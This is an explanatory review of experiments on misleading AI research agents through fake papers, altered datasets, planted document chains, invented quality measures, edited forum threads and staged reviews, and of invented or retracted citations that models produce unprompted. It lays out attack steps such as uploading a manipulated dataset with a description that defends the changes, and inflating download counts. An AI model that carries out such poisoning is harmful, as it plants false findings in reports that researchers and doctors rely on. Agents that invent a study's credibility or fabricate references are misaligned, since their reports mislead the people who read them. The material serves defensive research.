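Llama 3's rate in the middle column is low because it hardly used the tools, not because it was cautious. Of the eight runs in which it followed references, seven led to a fake paper. Zhan and colleagues sensibly treat the model as untested.

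A careful reader might open a fake paper to judge it, so what the agents did afterwards is better evidence of whether they recognised the fake. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 cited the fake survey as a key paper on Adam without noting anything odd. DeepSeek-V3 reported only medium confidence because it couldn't find the original papers, but it kept following the fake references. Claude often noticed that the paper that introduced Adam was missing from the results and fell back on what it remembered from training. Relying on memory would help much less with a drug trial published last month than with a famous method.

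Excluding Llama 3, agents that opened a fake paper spent 43 to 73 percent of their retrieval steps on fakes. Agents returned to fake papers repeatedly in fewer than 1 percent of runs, although the study's abstract mentions "infinite loops". More often, an agent went through the circle of fake papers once and used up its steps, or accepted the fake paper and cited it.

Zhan and colleagues also varied how respectable the fake papers looked. The agents opened fakes attributed to leading conferences and journals in 55 percent of runs, and those attributed to minor ones in 54 percent. They opened fakes with nonexistent venues and other suspicious details in only 26 percent, although GPT-4o opened these more than half the time. Once a paper appeared in their search results, the agents were deterred by obvious faults but barely influenced by the prestige of the venue. Journal reputation may still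 help a forged paper in a tool that ranks by it, such as Consensus.

### Why resisting false claims didn't protect against false references

Zhan and colleagues argue that the two halves of their study measure separate abilities. To accept a false claim, the agent has to treat a passage as true, which depends partly on the passage's wording. To follow a false reference, it only has to treat the next paper on a list as worth opening, which depends on how readily it uses its tools. When they trained a statistical model to predict success in one kind of attack and tested it on the other, its predictions were barely better than guessing, with scores of 0.55 and 0.58.

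The abstract goes further and claims that resistance to one attack "often increases vulnerability to the other". The results for the original models don't support this. Without Llama 3, Claude was the most resistant to both attacks and Qwen the least resistant to both. The newer models give better evidence that the abilities are separate:

| Model | Wrong verdicts, half the passages planted | Opened a fake paper | Steps spent on fakes |
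|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.3% | 58.0% | 18.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.1% | 51.1% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | 46.5% | 99.0% | 56.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 48.1% | 83.9% | 31.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 52.4% | 71.4% | 52.8% |

Sonnet 4.6 was the best at resisting false claims, yet it opened fake papers more often than GPT-5.2 and more than twice as often as its predecessor. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the worst at resisting false claims but opened fewer fake papers than Qwen3.5 or Kimi. Still, the two models that did best on claims also did best on references, so some of what protects against one attack probably protects against the other. Both models also left the fake papers quickly, which makes the high rates of opening them less worrying.

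Two simple defences made false passages succeed less often, but they also made the agents less useful. When the researchers told the agents to scrutinise what their tools returned, false passages succeeded in 14 percent of runs, down from 41 percent, and fake references stopped working. With no attack, however, the agents completed 54 percent of ordinary tasks, down from 83 percent. A filter for unusual text did worse on both measures, with false passages succeeding in 22 percent of runs and the agents completing 48 percent of ordinary tasks.

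### Altered datasets on public platforms

Some assistants also download data and analyse it. In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), of Carnegie Mellon University, tested whether an altered dataset could lead such an assistant to a false conclusion even when its user acts in good faith. The paper opens with a 1969 internal document in which the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote, "Doubt is our product". Companies that wanted to spread doubt used to need ghostwriters and professors willing to sign their work. With an altered dataset, they would need only an account on a site where anyone can post data, because honest researchers would then produce the misleading papers themselves.

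The attacker downloads a genuine dataset, changes it to support a chosen conclusion, writes a description that defends the changes, and uploads the result. The attacker doesn't plant any papers or instructions, and doesn't need an invented name like bixonimania because the altered data compete with genuine data on an ordinary subject.

Gyevnár and colleagues chose five subjects:

- **Hiring discrimination:** the original data ended in 2021, and the attacker added invented studies from later years.
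- **Fertility and immigration in Europe:** the attacker created a strong link between the two that the original data didn't show.
- **Motivation after using generative AI:** the attacker changed people's motivation scores for the tasks they did once the AI was gone.
- **Traffic stops of Black drivers in Philadelphia:** the attacker extended the data from 2018 to 2024 with an invented trend.
- **Safety of self-driving cars in California:** the attacker invented mileage figures and accidents, among other changes.

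The researchers made two versions of the data for each subject, which pointed to opposite conclusions. One researcher altered the data and another wrote the research requests, none of which mentioned a dataset. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro, all general coding agents rather than literature tools. Each of the three agents ran five times on every combination of five subjects, two versions and three wordings of the request, for a total of 450 runs.

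The agents retrieved the altered dataset in 84.2 percent of the runs. In 49.6 percent the attack fully succeeded, meaning false statistics or conclusions reached the final report without a caveat. In another 9.8 percent the report included them with a caveat or partial warning. The two opposite versions worked about equally well, so the attacker could apparently choose the conclusion.

The agents flagged a problem in only 27 of 450 runs (6 percent). In 23 of those runs, the agent attributed the problem to an honest mistake in the method or reporting, and in the other four it recognised that someone had manipulated the data.

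Some agents made the altered dataset seem more credible than the attacker had. One stated that it came from a pre-registered study (one whose researchers publish their plan in advance), though nobody had claimed this. Another wrote that a peer-reviewed paper cited the altered dataset, when the paper cited the original. In some runs, the agent had both versions and questioned the genuine one, repeating criticisms that the attacker had put in the description.

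### Differences between agents and subjects

Codex was the hardest to mislead. The attack fully succeeded in 31 percent of its runs, compared with 55 percent for Claude Code and 62 percent for Gemini CLI. Codex also flagged the data most often, but in only 11 percent of its runs, compared with 5 percent for Claude Code and 2 percent for Gemini CLI. Detection therefore explains only part of Codex's lower attack success rate.

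Among the five subjects, self-driving cars had the lowest rate of full success, at 36 percent, and motivation after using AI had the highest, at 69 percent. Gyevnár and colleagues point out that some of the requests about self-driving cars told the agent to examine differences in how accidents are reported, which may have made it more critical of the data. Motivation after using AI is a new question with mixed findings, so the models had little knowledge to compare the data with. This resembles the retrieval experiments described earlier, in which an attack worked best where few true documents competed. Both explanations were proposed after the results were known, and five subjects are too few to test them.

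The wording of the request also mattered. A one-sentence, neutral request led to a false conclusion in 61 percent of runs, compared with 27 percent for a long request for a critical analysis. Detection hardly changed, at 3 and 6 percent respectively. Gyevnár and colleagues explain that the critical requests often led the agent to use search terms too specific to retrieve the dataset.

Agents retrieved the dataset in 77 percent of runs, down from 91 percent, but this explains only about a quarter of the improvement. If they had treated the dataset the same way after downloading it, false conclusions would have fallen to about 52 percent, not 27. Most of the improvement came from agents that downloaded the dataset but put it aside because it wasn't peer-reviewed or couldn't answer the more demanding question. These were good reasons, but the agents didn't realise that the data were false. An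 attacker who knew what such requests usually ask for could design the dataset to fit.

### A scientist persona and a provenance audit

Gyevnár and colleagues then tried two remedies that any user could add to an agent. One was a scientist persona, an instruction that describes the agent as honest, critical and careful with statistics. The other combined this persona with an audit of the data's provenance, the record of where a dataset came from and who vouches for it. The audit has five parts:

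1. Look for credible papers that cite the dataset.
2. Look at signs of popularity, such as downloads, stars and citations.
3. Run simple statistical checks for impossible or odd values.
4. Compare the dataset with others on the same subject.
5. Consider whether someone may have manipulated it on purpose.

They used the neutral one-sentence requests, which had been the most vulnerable, and ran each condition 150 times.

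| Condition | Used the altered data | Full or partial success | Flagged the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 86.0% | 77.3% | 8.0% |
| Scientist persona | 80.7% | 55.3% | 30.7% |
| Persona and provenance audit | 40.0% | 8.7% | 77.3% |

The attack still fully succeeded in 16.7 percent of the runs with the persona, and in none with the audit. The persona hardly affected whether agents analysed the false data, but it made them more careful about their conclusions. With the audit, many agents stopped before analysing the data.

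The attack fully succeeded in none of the 150 runs, which is an excellent result, but agents still analysed the false data in 60 of them. In 13 of those 60, false results reached the report with a caveat or a partial warning, which a user who reads only the main finding may overlook. In the other 47, the agent identified the manipulation or kept the results out of the report. Zero cases in 150 runs is also consistent with a true rate of full success as high as about 2 percent.

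The audit rarely rejected good data, though in three runs the agents advised against a genuine dataset because it contained real statistical oddities. Every run included an altered dataset, so the test can't measure how often agents would raise alarms in ordinary research when no dataset has been altered.

Counting a warning from any of the three agents raised detection with the audit by 19 points, to 96 percent, because the agents tended to flag the data in different runs. Running all three would triple the computing and produce more false alarms.

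Gyevnár and colleagues compared the scores the agents gave each part of the audit with the agents' final risk ratings. Inconsistency with other datasets was by far the best predictor of a high rating, followed by statistical anomalies. Signs of popularity and papers citing the data were weaker predictors. But the agents had derived the final ratings from these same scores, so the analysis shows how much weight they gave each part. The researchers would have had to remove the parts one at a time to show which one stops attacks.

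The study didn't test an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows about the audit and prepares for it. The attacker could inflate a dataset's download count on three of the four platforms, which count the owner's own downloads, and could add stars from fake accounts. Gyevnár told the Hungarian news site Qubit, in *Magyar kutató figyelmeztet* (2026), that the audit's reliance on such easily manipulated signals is a major limitation. The attacker could also plant papers that cite the dataset. Even without planted papers, a model may not be able to tell whether a paper exists. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models with web search on 100 references, half of them invalid, and found that they were right only 38 percent of the time on average. Comparison with other datasets is harder to defeat, because the attacker would have to alter several of them or choose a subject that has only one.

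### Retrieval and recognition

POTEMKIN's test with claims always included false passages in the search results, so it measures only what a model does after retrieval. Gyevnár and colleagues followed the data from search to conclusion. The agents retrieved the altered data in 379 of the 450 runs (84 percent), and the attack fully succeeded in 223 of those 379 (59 percent). These two rates are the retrieval and post-retrieval factors in the formula given earlier, and multiplying them gives an overall success rate of about one half.

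The retrieval figure is probably the less reliable of the two. To avoid spreading false data, the researchers kept the altered datasets in private repositories and wrote a tool that made them look public and searched all four platforms at once. The agents were told to use this tool before searching the wider web. A real attacker can't rely on agents having such a tool or instruction. Gyevnár and colleagues note that the tool returned many other datasets for each search, and that in a small check without the instruction, the agents still looked for data and downloaded it. This makes it likely that agents would search the platforms on their own, but not that they would find an attacker's dataset 84 percent of the time.

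This objection applies less to the low detection rate. Agents flagged a problem in only 7 percent of the runs in which they had downloaded the altered data, and that figure doesn't depend on how they found the data. But it does depend on the subjects, which were all social questions on which experts disagree. In physics or medicine, models may have firmer knowledge to check against, although a falsehood there may also take more expertise to notice. The tests were also limited to datasets in tables and relied on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to classify the outcomes, though it agreed well with a person who checked a tenth of them.

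Retrieving more evidence didn't reliably correct the agents in either study. Most of POTEMKIN's models gave many wrong verdicts even when they had nine untouched passages, and some of Gyevnár's agents used the altered data to discredit the genuine data. Agents did better when told exactly what to compare, but this takes extra work for every source. A user is more likely to accept that work for one dataset supporting a new paper than for each of the twenty papers supporting a quick answer about sleeping pills.

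Altered data that nobody catches during the research may be hard to trace afterwards. When Qubit asked Gyevnár whether anyone could later identify published studies that had used such data, he was not very optimistic that this would always be possible, because every paper would have to state which data its researchers used and how, and too few papers still do this.

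## How one planted source can redirect a multi-step research agent

The first sources a deep research agent reads influence what it searches for next, so a planted document can redirect its later searches as well as supply a false answer. However, those later searches also give the agent more chances to correct a mistake than a simple assistant has.

### From a single search to a loop

PoisonedRAG, the attack behind many of the retrieval results above, was designed for systems that search once. A false passage in such a system can spoil the answer it is used for, but it has no effect on any other search. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FORGE*, point out that deep research agents break this assumption. The agents they describe run a first search before they plan, so even the first plan depends on what that search returns. With *q* for the user's question, *D₀* for the first results,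 *L* for the model that plans and *T* for the list of sub-questions:

$$T = L(q, D_0)$$

The agent then runs a search for each sub-question and summarises what it finds. It can use the summaries to write further sub-questions, which start another round. After the last round, it writes the report from all the summaries.

Suppose the doctor gives such an agent the question about sleeping pills and falls. In the first round it reads a planted review, which correctly says that sedatives make older people unsteady and then argues that researchers should compare pills by their "dawn sway score", an invented measure. The review makes no false claims about any particular pill. The agent adds a sub-question about how common pills compare on dawn sway. No real researcher has used the term, so the search returns two planted trials, and one company's pill does best in both. The agent now has three sources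 that seem to agree. A search on the doctor's own question might have ranked the two trials far too low for the agent to find them, but they only had to match the sub-question that the review led it to add.

Other features of deep research make an attacker's work harder. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Security of Deep Research Agents* that the agent writes its own queries, so an attacker knows at most the topic, and that nobody outside a commercial search engine can inspect how it ranks pages. Of the 34 studies they reviewed on attacks and defences for search agents and similar systems, only nine dealt with planning.

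### FORGE, a set of documents that argue together

Pan and colleagues designed their attack, also called FORGE, around the loop. The attacker can't see the model, its prompts, the retriever's workings or the user's question, but chooses a topic and a false story about it, then plants up to five documents. Each document starts from an uncontroversial premise and builds to a claim, and later documents present the earlier claims as established findings. The last document presents the false story as the conclusion. In one set, on commercial nuclear fusion, the false story was that mainstream magnetic fusion had failed and that a rival method, sonofusion, was taking over.

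The researchers tested two settings. In the local setting, the attacker controlled the agent's document store. In the web setting, the researchers mixed the planted documents with real web search results and ranked them together, so a planted document had to displace a genuine one. They didn't put anything on the live web. The main tests used GPT Researcher, an open-source agent, with three older OpenAI models.

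To measure the damage to a long report, Pan and colleagues created a score called PRISM. A language model extracts 30 claims from the report and decides which of them match the planted documents. Each claim *c* has a weight *w*:

$$\text{PRISM} = \frac{\sum_{c} \text{infected}(c) \times w(c)}{\sum_{c} w(c)}$$

"Infected" is 1 for a claim that matches the planted documents and 0 for any other. The weight is 4 for a checkable fact, 5 for a recommendation, 6 for a comparative judgement, 7 for a claim about cause and effect, and 8 for a framing claim, which tells the reader how to see the whole subject. A report with ten factual claims and five of each other kind has a total weight of 170. If two causal claims and three framing claims match, PRISM is (2 × 7 + 3 × 8)/170, or 22 percent, although only 17 percent of the claims match.

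The researchers chose the weights themselves and didn't test them on readers, but five other weightings of the claims gave the same pattern. PRISM may slightly overstate the harm, because the planted documents also contain true premises that a report could repeat without misleading anyone.

With five planted documents, PRISM averaged 26.4 percent over 25 questions in the web setting. The local setting averaged 28.0 percent, calculated from the published category results, so competition from real pages made little difference with that many planted documents. In the web setting, trend forecasts were the most vulnerable, at 35 percent, and method comparisons were the least vulnerable, at 14 percent.

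Only five documents on the whole web made up 52 percent of what the agent retrieved. The simulation also left out spam filtering and website reputation, and Pan and colleagues say the web figures are an upper bound. Scores on other agents were much lower. On a set of ten questions, PRISM was 38.5 percent for GPT Researcher, 15.9 percent for DeerFlow and 7.5 percent for Perplexica, which filters its sources more strictly.

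### Whether the plan or the evidence does the damage

A poisoned plan and a large amount of poisoned evidence normally occur together. To separate their effects, Pan and colleagues saved the lists of sub-questions from runs with one planted document and from runs with five, then reused each list with either one or five planted documents available to retrieve. The table shows the PRISM scores.

| Sub-questions taken from | One planted document available | Five available |
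|---|---|---|
| Runs with one planted document | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| Runs with five planted documents | 22.8% | 29.5% |

With the less poisoned plan, adding four more planted documents did no further harm, because the agent wasn't asking questions that they answered. Changing the plan raised the score by almost nine points, even with only one planted document available. The combination in the bottom right corner repeats the main web test, which scored 26.4 percent, so chance alone can probably move a score by about three points, well below the effect of the plan.

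Pan and colleagues' defence, Root Query Anchoring, acts on the agent's plan by showing the model the user's original question again whenever it proposes new sub-questions. On the ten-question set, PRISM fell from 38.5 to 18.3 percent, and a standard score for report quality rose from 0.50 to 0.62. Retrieving more documents reduced PRISM to 23.9 percent, and filtering for unusual text reduced it to 29.3 percent. Anchoring leaves the planted documents in the search results, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could keep them there by wording them like the original question.

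### Agenda seeding, or changing what counts as better

FORGE plants a false story and a chain of reasons for it. Luo and colleagues tested agenda seeding, an attack closer to the dawn sway example. The attacker invents a measure on which a product scores highest, instead of arguing that the product is the best.

One experiment used a closed collection of web pages about 20 kinds of consumer product, with five invented models of each kind. For each kind, one model was clearly the best by ordinary standards, and the attacker wanted to promote the third-best. An agent had three rounds of searching before it wrote a buying recommendation. With no attack, it recommended the best model every time.

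Each attack added three pages. In agenda seeding, one was a buying guide that agreed with mainstream opinion, never mentioned the attacker's product, and introduced an invented measure as something most reviews overlook. The other two discussed this measure and reported that the attacker's product ranked first on it. For comparison, Luo and colleagues also tested three pages of ordinary promotion, and the same pages with an added instruction to AI assistants. The table shows how often the agent recommended the attacker's product, with each figure based on 100 runs.

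| Attack | 18 genuine pages on the product type | 6 genuine pages |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion | 0% | 6% |
| Promotion with an instruction | 5% | 1% |
| Agenda seeding | 16% | 28% |

Promotion failed because the agent weighed it against genuine reviews that contradicted it. No genuine page mentioned the invented measure, so none contradicted it, and at least 96 percent of the reports under agenda seeding discussed it. The three models differed in how they then used the measure. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash included it in all its reports but seldom based the ranking on it, and recommended the attacker's product in only 2.5 and 7.5 percent of runs. Qwen3.8-Flash recommended the product in 22.5 and 47.5 percent.

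The plan mattered less here than in FORGE. Agents searched for the invented measure in 72 percent of runs with the larger set of pages and 88 percent with the smaller one, but in many runs their first, general queries had already found the pages about it. For two of the three models, removing the buying guide, so that nothing prompted the agent to look for the measure, lowered the success rate only from 12.5 to 10 percent on the larger set and from 27.5 to 18.8 percent on the smaller one. The pages were easy to find in such a small collection. An attacker whose pages had to compete with many others might depend on the plan much more.

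Luo and colleagues report that anchoring to the original question did not reduce the success rate of agenda seeding, which was 20 percent with and without it. Their version of anchoring discarded follow-up queries whose embeddings were too far from the original question's, and it caught only 39 percent of the queries about the invented measure. Pan and colleagues tested a different version, which changes how the model writes the queries, and nobody has shown how well that would work against agenda seeding. It might not do much better, because a question about a new measure of quality is a reasonable follow-up to a question about which product is best.

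A detector for hidden instructions had no effect either, since agenda seeding doesn't use any. Telling the agent to rely only on claims with several independent sources reduced the attack's success rate to 8.8 percent, but it also made the agent miss the best product in 14 percent of runs with no attack, often because the agent declined to choose.

### A few words on a page the agent already trusts

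FORGE and agenda seeding both need new documents to rank well. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied an attacker who edits a page that already ranks well. An agent may write dozens of different queries, but on many subjects the queries keep returning the same few forum threads and videos. Anyone can comment on these threads without knowing the user's question.

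The researchers ran 176 questions on 11 subjects, such as restaurants and cancelling a subscription, through three open-source agents. They found the user-written page that came up most often for each subject and added about 13 words promoting an invented business or product. A program inserted the words into the search results before the agent received them, so the real pages stayed unchanged.

| Agent | Retrieved the altered page | Cited it | Named the invented product | Named it, if the page was retrieved |
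|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61% | 61% | 31% | 51% |
| STORM | 76% | 55% | 37% | 49% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 34% | 22% | 38% |

The paper's abstract says that agents retrieved the text in 57 to 76 percent of runs and cited it in 38 to 51 percent of reports. The second range comes from the last column, which covers only runs that retrieved the page. Across all runs, 22 to 37 percent of reports named the invented product.

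Those rates also assume that the planted text appears in the preview that a search engine shows for each page. The researchers put the 13 words directly into this preview, which is only about 25 words long, but a real attacker can't choose which part of a thread it shows. In a harder test, the researchers added about 130 words to the end of full threads, on three pages per subject. Between 18 and 31 percent of all reports still named the product, although the planted text was less than 4 percent of what the agents had retrieved. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model.

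Commercial agents differ greatly in how much they rely on user-written pages, which made up 12.1 percent of the citations from Gemini Deep Research but 0.4 percent of those from OpenAI's agent. Results on medical subjects were mixed. For the two subjects about supplements, agents almost never retrieved the altered page. But on 460 questions taken from online communities that discuss supplements and poorly tested drugs, the agent retrieved altered text in 21.5 percent of runs, and in 10 percent of runs it recommended a compound that doesn't exist.

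### False sources that seem to confirm one another

An assistant can guard against one bad page by checking its claims against other sources, so an attacker has reason to plant those too. In March 2026 a televised consumer investigation invented a fitness tracker, the "Apollo-9", and spread false expert reviews, rankings and testimonials for it online. Several chatbots then listed it among their top choices.

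Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite this case in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* and measured how much the appearance of support matters. They changed only how the planted pages presented a false claim, keeping the claim, the invented brand and the number of planted pages the same. At the first level, the pages just asserted the claim. The second level worked it into ordinary guides and reviews, and the third added certifications, test reports and user feedback that seemed to confirm it. Ten agents answered 120 shopping questions at each level, using a collection of 72,039 real pages and 770 planted ones.

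The table shows how often the final answer endorsed the invented brand in runs where the agent found it. Even calling the brand "worth considering" counted as an endorsement. The second figure in each cell is for agents whose prompt warned them about false evidence.

| Agent | Bare claim | Claim in context | Claim with apparent support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30%, warned 17% | 39%, warned 20% | 52%, warned 33% |
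| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33%, warned 33% | 48%, warned 49% | 47%, warned 43% |
| Kimi K3 | 38%, warned 11% | 32%, warned 24% | 36%, warned 19% |
| Average of all ten | 43%, warned 29% | 48%, warned 36% | 51%, warned 39% |

These models are much newer than those in most of the other experiments, yet about half the time they still endorsed a brand that doesn't exist. Without the warning, apparent support raised the average by only eight points, partly because the bare claim already worked well. Apparent support had a larger effect on whether agents noticed that the evidence was unreliable. Their average score for this fell from 1.02 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 2.

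The warning raised the share of runs in which an agent found independent evidence about the brand from about 2 to 17 percent. Of the 23 warned agents that first accepted the brand and then found independent evidence, 17 dropped it. These figures from Bi and colleagues don't quite fit their conclusion that such checks rarely lead an agent to change its mind. The sample is tiny, but the main problem seems to be that agents seldom check a claim after accepting it, not that they ignore the result when they do.

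One convincing document may be enough to redirect an agent. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, gave agents 100 research tasks and, for each, a false document that usually looked like a paper from a respected institution. An average of 54.7 percent of reports reached the false conclusion when the document was included, and none did without it. Five models had each judged every document misleading beforehand, and three of them ran the open-source agents in the test. As with the impossible statistics discussed earlier, the models could recognise the falsehood when asked about it alone but often accepted it during a longer task.

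Adding more false documents after the first made little difference in these tests, but FORGE's score rose as Pan and colleagues added documents. This may be because the studies measured different things. These tests measured whether a report adopted a given conclusion, so a second document couldn't add to the result once the first had succeeded. PRISM can keep rising as the false story spreads through the rest of the report.

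### What carries over to scholarly indexes

The attack through forum comments is the least likely to work on an agent that searches only papers, because nobody can add a sentence to someone else's article in PubMed. The pattern it exploits may still exist, since an agent probably finds the same few reviews for every question about sleeping pills and falls. Authors can post new versions of their own arXiv preprints, so a preprint could change after it has become well known. None of these studies tested that.

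The FORGE attack needs several documents, and in a scholarly index each has to be a paper. Bixonimania's inventor got two absurd preprints online within weeks, so this takes some effort but is not much of a barrier. An agent that reads only abstracts would miss much of the reasoning in each document, which should weaken the attack. When Pan and colleagues tested separate documents that didn't build on one another, PRISM was 27.9 percent when each document contained its own chain of reasoning and 20.6 percent when the documents didn't.

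Agenda seeding seems the most worrying for science. Researchers introduce new scales and outcome measures all the time, so looking up an unfamiliar one is a normal part of an agent's research. Ranking by citations gives little protection, because if only planted papers mention a measure, a keyword search for it will return no genuine papers to rank above them.

The products in the agenda-seeding test and the promoted brands in Bi and colleagues' test were invented, so the models had no prior knowledge that could contradict the planted pages. If the question were about an established sleeping pill, the models would have some prior knowledge and could also find many real trials. Zhu and colleagues' result is the strongest reason not to rely on these safeguards, because their tasks were research questions and their planted documents imitated papers. However, they inserted the documents directly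 into the agents' search results, and a real forgery would have to appear there without that help.

### Whether more searching corrects an early error

The experiments seem to disagree about whether more research steps make an agent easier to redirect. In all four of Bi and colleagues' comparisons, models endorsed the invented brand less often when they could keep searching than when they were limited to one search. In Luo and colleagues' test, the attacker's product won in 5 of 80 runs with one round and 10 of 80 with three, and the share of reports that mentioned the invented measure rose from 65 to 95 percent.

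Pan and colleagues found that with three planted documents, PRISM stayed between 13 and 16 percent however many levels of follow-up research they allowed. But shallow reports tended to present the false story openly as a perspective on the subject, while deeper ones repeated parts of it as plain facts and measurements, which a reader is less likely to question.

Differences in what the agents search for later probably explain much of the disagreement. If the doctor's agent searches again for trials of the pill, it will find real ones, which may outweigh the planted review. But if it searches for the dawn sway score, every result will come from the attacker, and each further search will make the false measure look better established. Agents also seem to do better when they have time to correct the error. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, agents adopted the false conclusion in 40.5 percent of reports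 when they saw it before starting research and 44.2 percent when they saw it midway, but far more often when they saw it just before writing.

An agent could track which of its searches were prompted by a single source. Luo and colleagues tested this by labelling pages found through a term that only one website had mentioned and telling the agent not to base its conclusion on them. This reduced the success rate of agenda seeding from 20 to 15 percent of runs and did not reduce accuracy when there was no attack. The labels had almost no effect when the attacker introduced the term on two websites.

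*FALCA* (2026) describes a training method that checks claims earlier. A second component, the Falsifier, challenges each candidate answer before the agent can use it in later rounds. The agent drops answers that fail and runs new searches to address unresolved doubts. For this to help with the doctor's question, the agent would have to ask whether anyone other than the review's authors has ever used a dawn sway score, and ask it before looking up which pill scores best.

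## Invented references and retracted papers when nobody is attacking

Assistants also cite invented and retracted papers when no attacker is involved. Researchers sometimes copy these citations into their own papers, which other assistants then search.

### Four errors in a citation

Suppose the assistant writes that the sleeping pill doubles the risk of falls and cites a trial. The trial may not exist. If it does, the reference may contain errors, the trial may not support the claim, or the journal may have retracted the paper.

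A fabricated reference is a citation to a work that doesn't exist. A language model writes a reference by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, and references are so regular that it can always produce a plausible one, whether or not it remembers a suitable paper. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) argues that training and testing encourage this because they reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right scores 0.1 points more on average than "I don't know".

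Authors can end up with fabricated references even when they start from real papers. In July 2026 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) retracted a commentary on the ageing brain. 李 and 梅 (2026) report in *谁的锅？* that its authors had asked Microsoft's Copilot to turn a list of PubMed ID numbers into formatted references and hadn't checked the result. Most of the references don't appear in any public database. An ID number doesn't indicate a paper's title, so a model that doesn't look up the number has to guess.

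Wrong details appear when a model reproduces part of a reference from memory and makes up the rest. It often gets the title and first author right but invents the co-authors, perhaps because other texts tend to give only the first author and "et al."

A citation may be accurate in every detail and still not support the sentence it is attached to. This can happen when a model turns a cautious finding into a firm one, or when an author writes the claim first and looks for a source later. In CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*, Maxim Topaz, a medical AI researcher at Columbia University, said that fabricated references arise when authors state a fact and ask an AI tool for a citation. Given the same request, a tool with search would probably return the nearest real paper, whether or not it supports the claim.

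AI research assistants cite retracted papers as sound because most of these papers looked sound when they were published. The model may have been trained on a paper before the journal retracted it, or the search index may hold an old copy.

Live search helps most with fabricated references, because the assistant can start from the record of a real paper. It also helps with citation details if the software copies them from that record instead of having the model write them. It doesn't guarantee that the paper supports the claim, and it reveals a retraction only if the index marks the paper as retracted and the assistant takes this into account. Search can even make an unsupported claim harder to expose, because a doctor can catch an invented trial by looking it up but has to read a real one to find out that it doesn't support the claim.

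### What models cite from memory

Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, tested how well models supply references without search. They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked the models to supply it in full. They then searched for each title the models gave in PubMed, OpenAlex, Google Scholar and Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications.

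Of 24,518 responses, 55 percent named a paper that was not in any of the four databases. Another 31 percent named a real paper and gave an identifier that led to it. In 12 percent, the paper was real but the identifier was missing or wrong. For example, a model gave a heart disease study the identifier of an orthodontics paper. The models declined to answer in the remaining 2 percent. Only 15 percent of all responses were correct in every detail.

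The differences between models matter more than the average. The smallest model, Ministral 3B, fabricated 98 percent of its references, and in every family with several sizes, the smallest model found the fewest real papers. The table shows results for five larger models.

| Model | Real paper with a working identifier | Authors correct in those references |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% |
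| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% |
| GPT-4o | 47.1% | 29.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.4% | 21.6% |

Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 were almost equally good at naming real papers, but most of Sonnet's references had the wrong authors. Checking only whether a paper exists would miss this difference.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, at 10 percent, but it declined 52 percent of the requests. Among the references it supplied, 21 percent were fabricated, compared with 13 percent for Sonnet 4.5, which rarely declined. Declining is better than inventing a paper, but the references Opus 4.8 supplied still needed checking.

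The task may have been unusually hard. In 50 of the 69 passages, the missing reference was already fabricated in the published paper, so there may be no real paper that fits. Topaz and colleagues say that adjusting for the mix of passages made little difference, but they don't report separate rates for those 50 passages and the other 19.

The wording of a request also affects how often models invent citations. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) compared prompts in law, medicine and academic research. With neutral wording, legal questions had the lowest fabrication rate, about 18 percent. When the prompt made clear that citations were expected, the legal rate rose above the academic one and came within a percentage point of the medical one. Part of the increase came from the models citing more, and the low starting rate was partly due to legal citations that nobody could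 check.

Newer models seem to invent far fewer references. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated a 2023 experiment in which 55 percent of ChatGPT's citations were fake. GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented any, though some other models still did. Queen and Zou classify the 2023 finding as expired, which they define as no more than a fifth of the original effect remaining. If the effect is the fabrication rate itself, the rate is now 11 percent or less.

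Queen and Zou's results are hard to compare with those of Topaz and colleagues, who found that the five models released in 2026 still fabricated 35 percent of their references. Queen and Zou tested some newer models, but the tasks also differed. A model writing a short literature review can choose papers it remembers well, which it can't do when it has to fill a particular gap. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* notes that Queen and Zou's analysis was a blog post without peer review, and quotes Topaz as saying that many people still use older models.

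### Chatbots asked to find medical papers

In *Errors in AI-Assisted Retrieval of Medical Literature* (2026), Gao, Zhang and colleagues tested the free versions of five chatbots between July and December 2025. They randomly chose 40 articles from four leading medical journals, gave each chatbot the abstracts, and asked for ten related references per article, with identifiers and a Google Scholar link. They told the chatbots to confirm the details, then checked all 2,000 references by hand.

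Gao and colleagues call a reference a complete miss if nothing they checked was correct, and 47.8 percent of the references were complete misses. A complete miss can still be a real paper. A reference could earn a point for a correct DOI (the permanent identifier that most publishers assign to papers), PubMed ID, or Google Scholar link, or for appearing in the original article's reference list. A real paper that the article hadn't cited would therefore be a complete miss if the chatbot got both identifiers and the link wrong. So 47.8 percent is roughly an upper limit on the share of invented papers.

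The table shows how many of each chatbot's 400 references met each test. The last column also includes references to the original article itself.

| Chatbot | Correct DOI | Correct PubMed ID | Correct Google Scholar link | Cited by the article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 253 | 146 | 346 | 149 |
| ChatGPT | 193 | 131 | 220 | 118 |
| DeepSeek | 70 | 33 | 177 | 49 |
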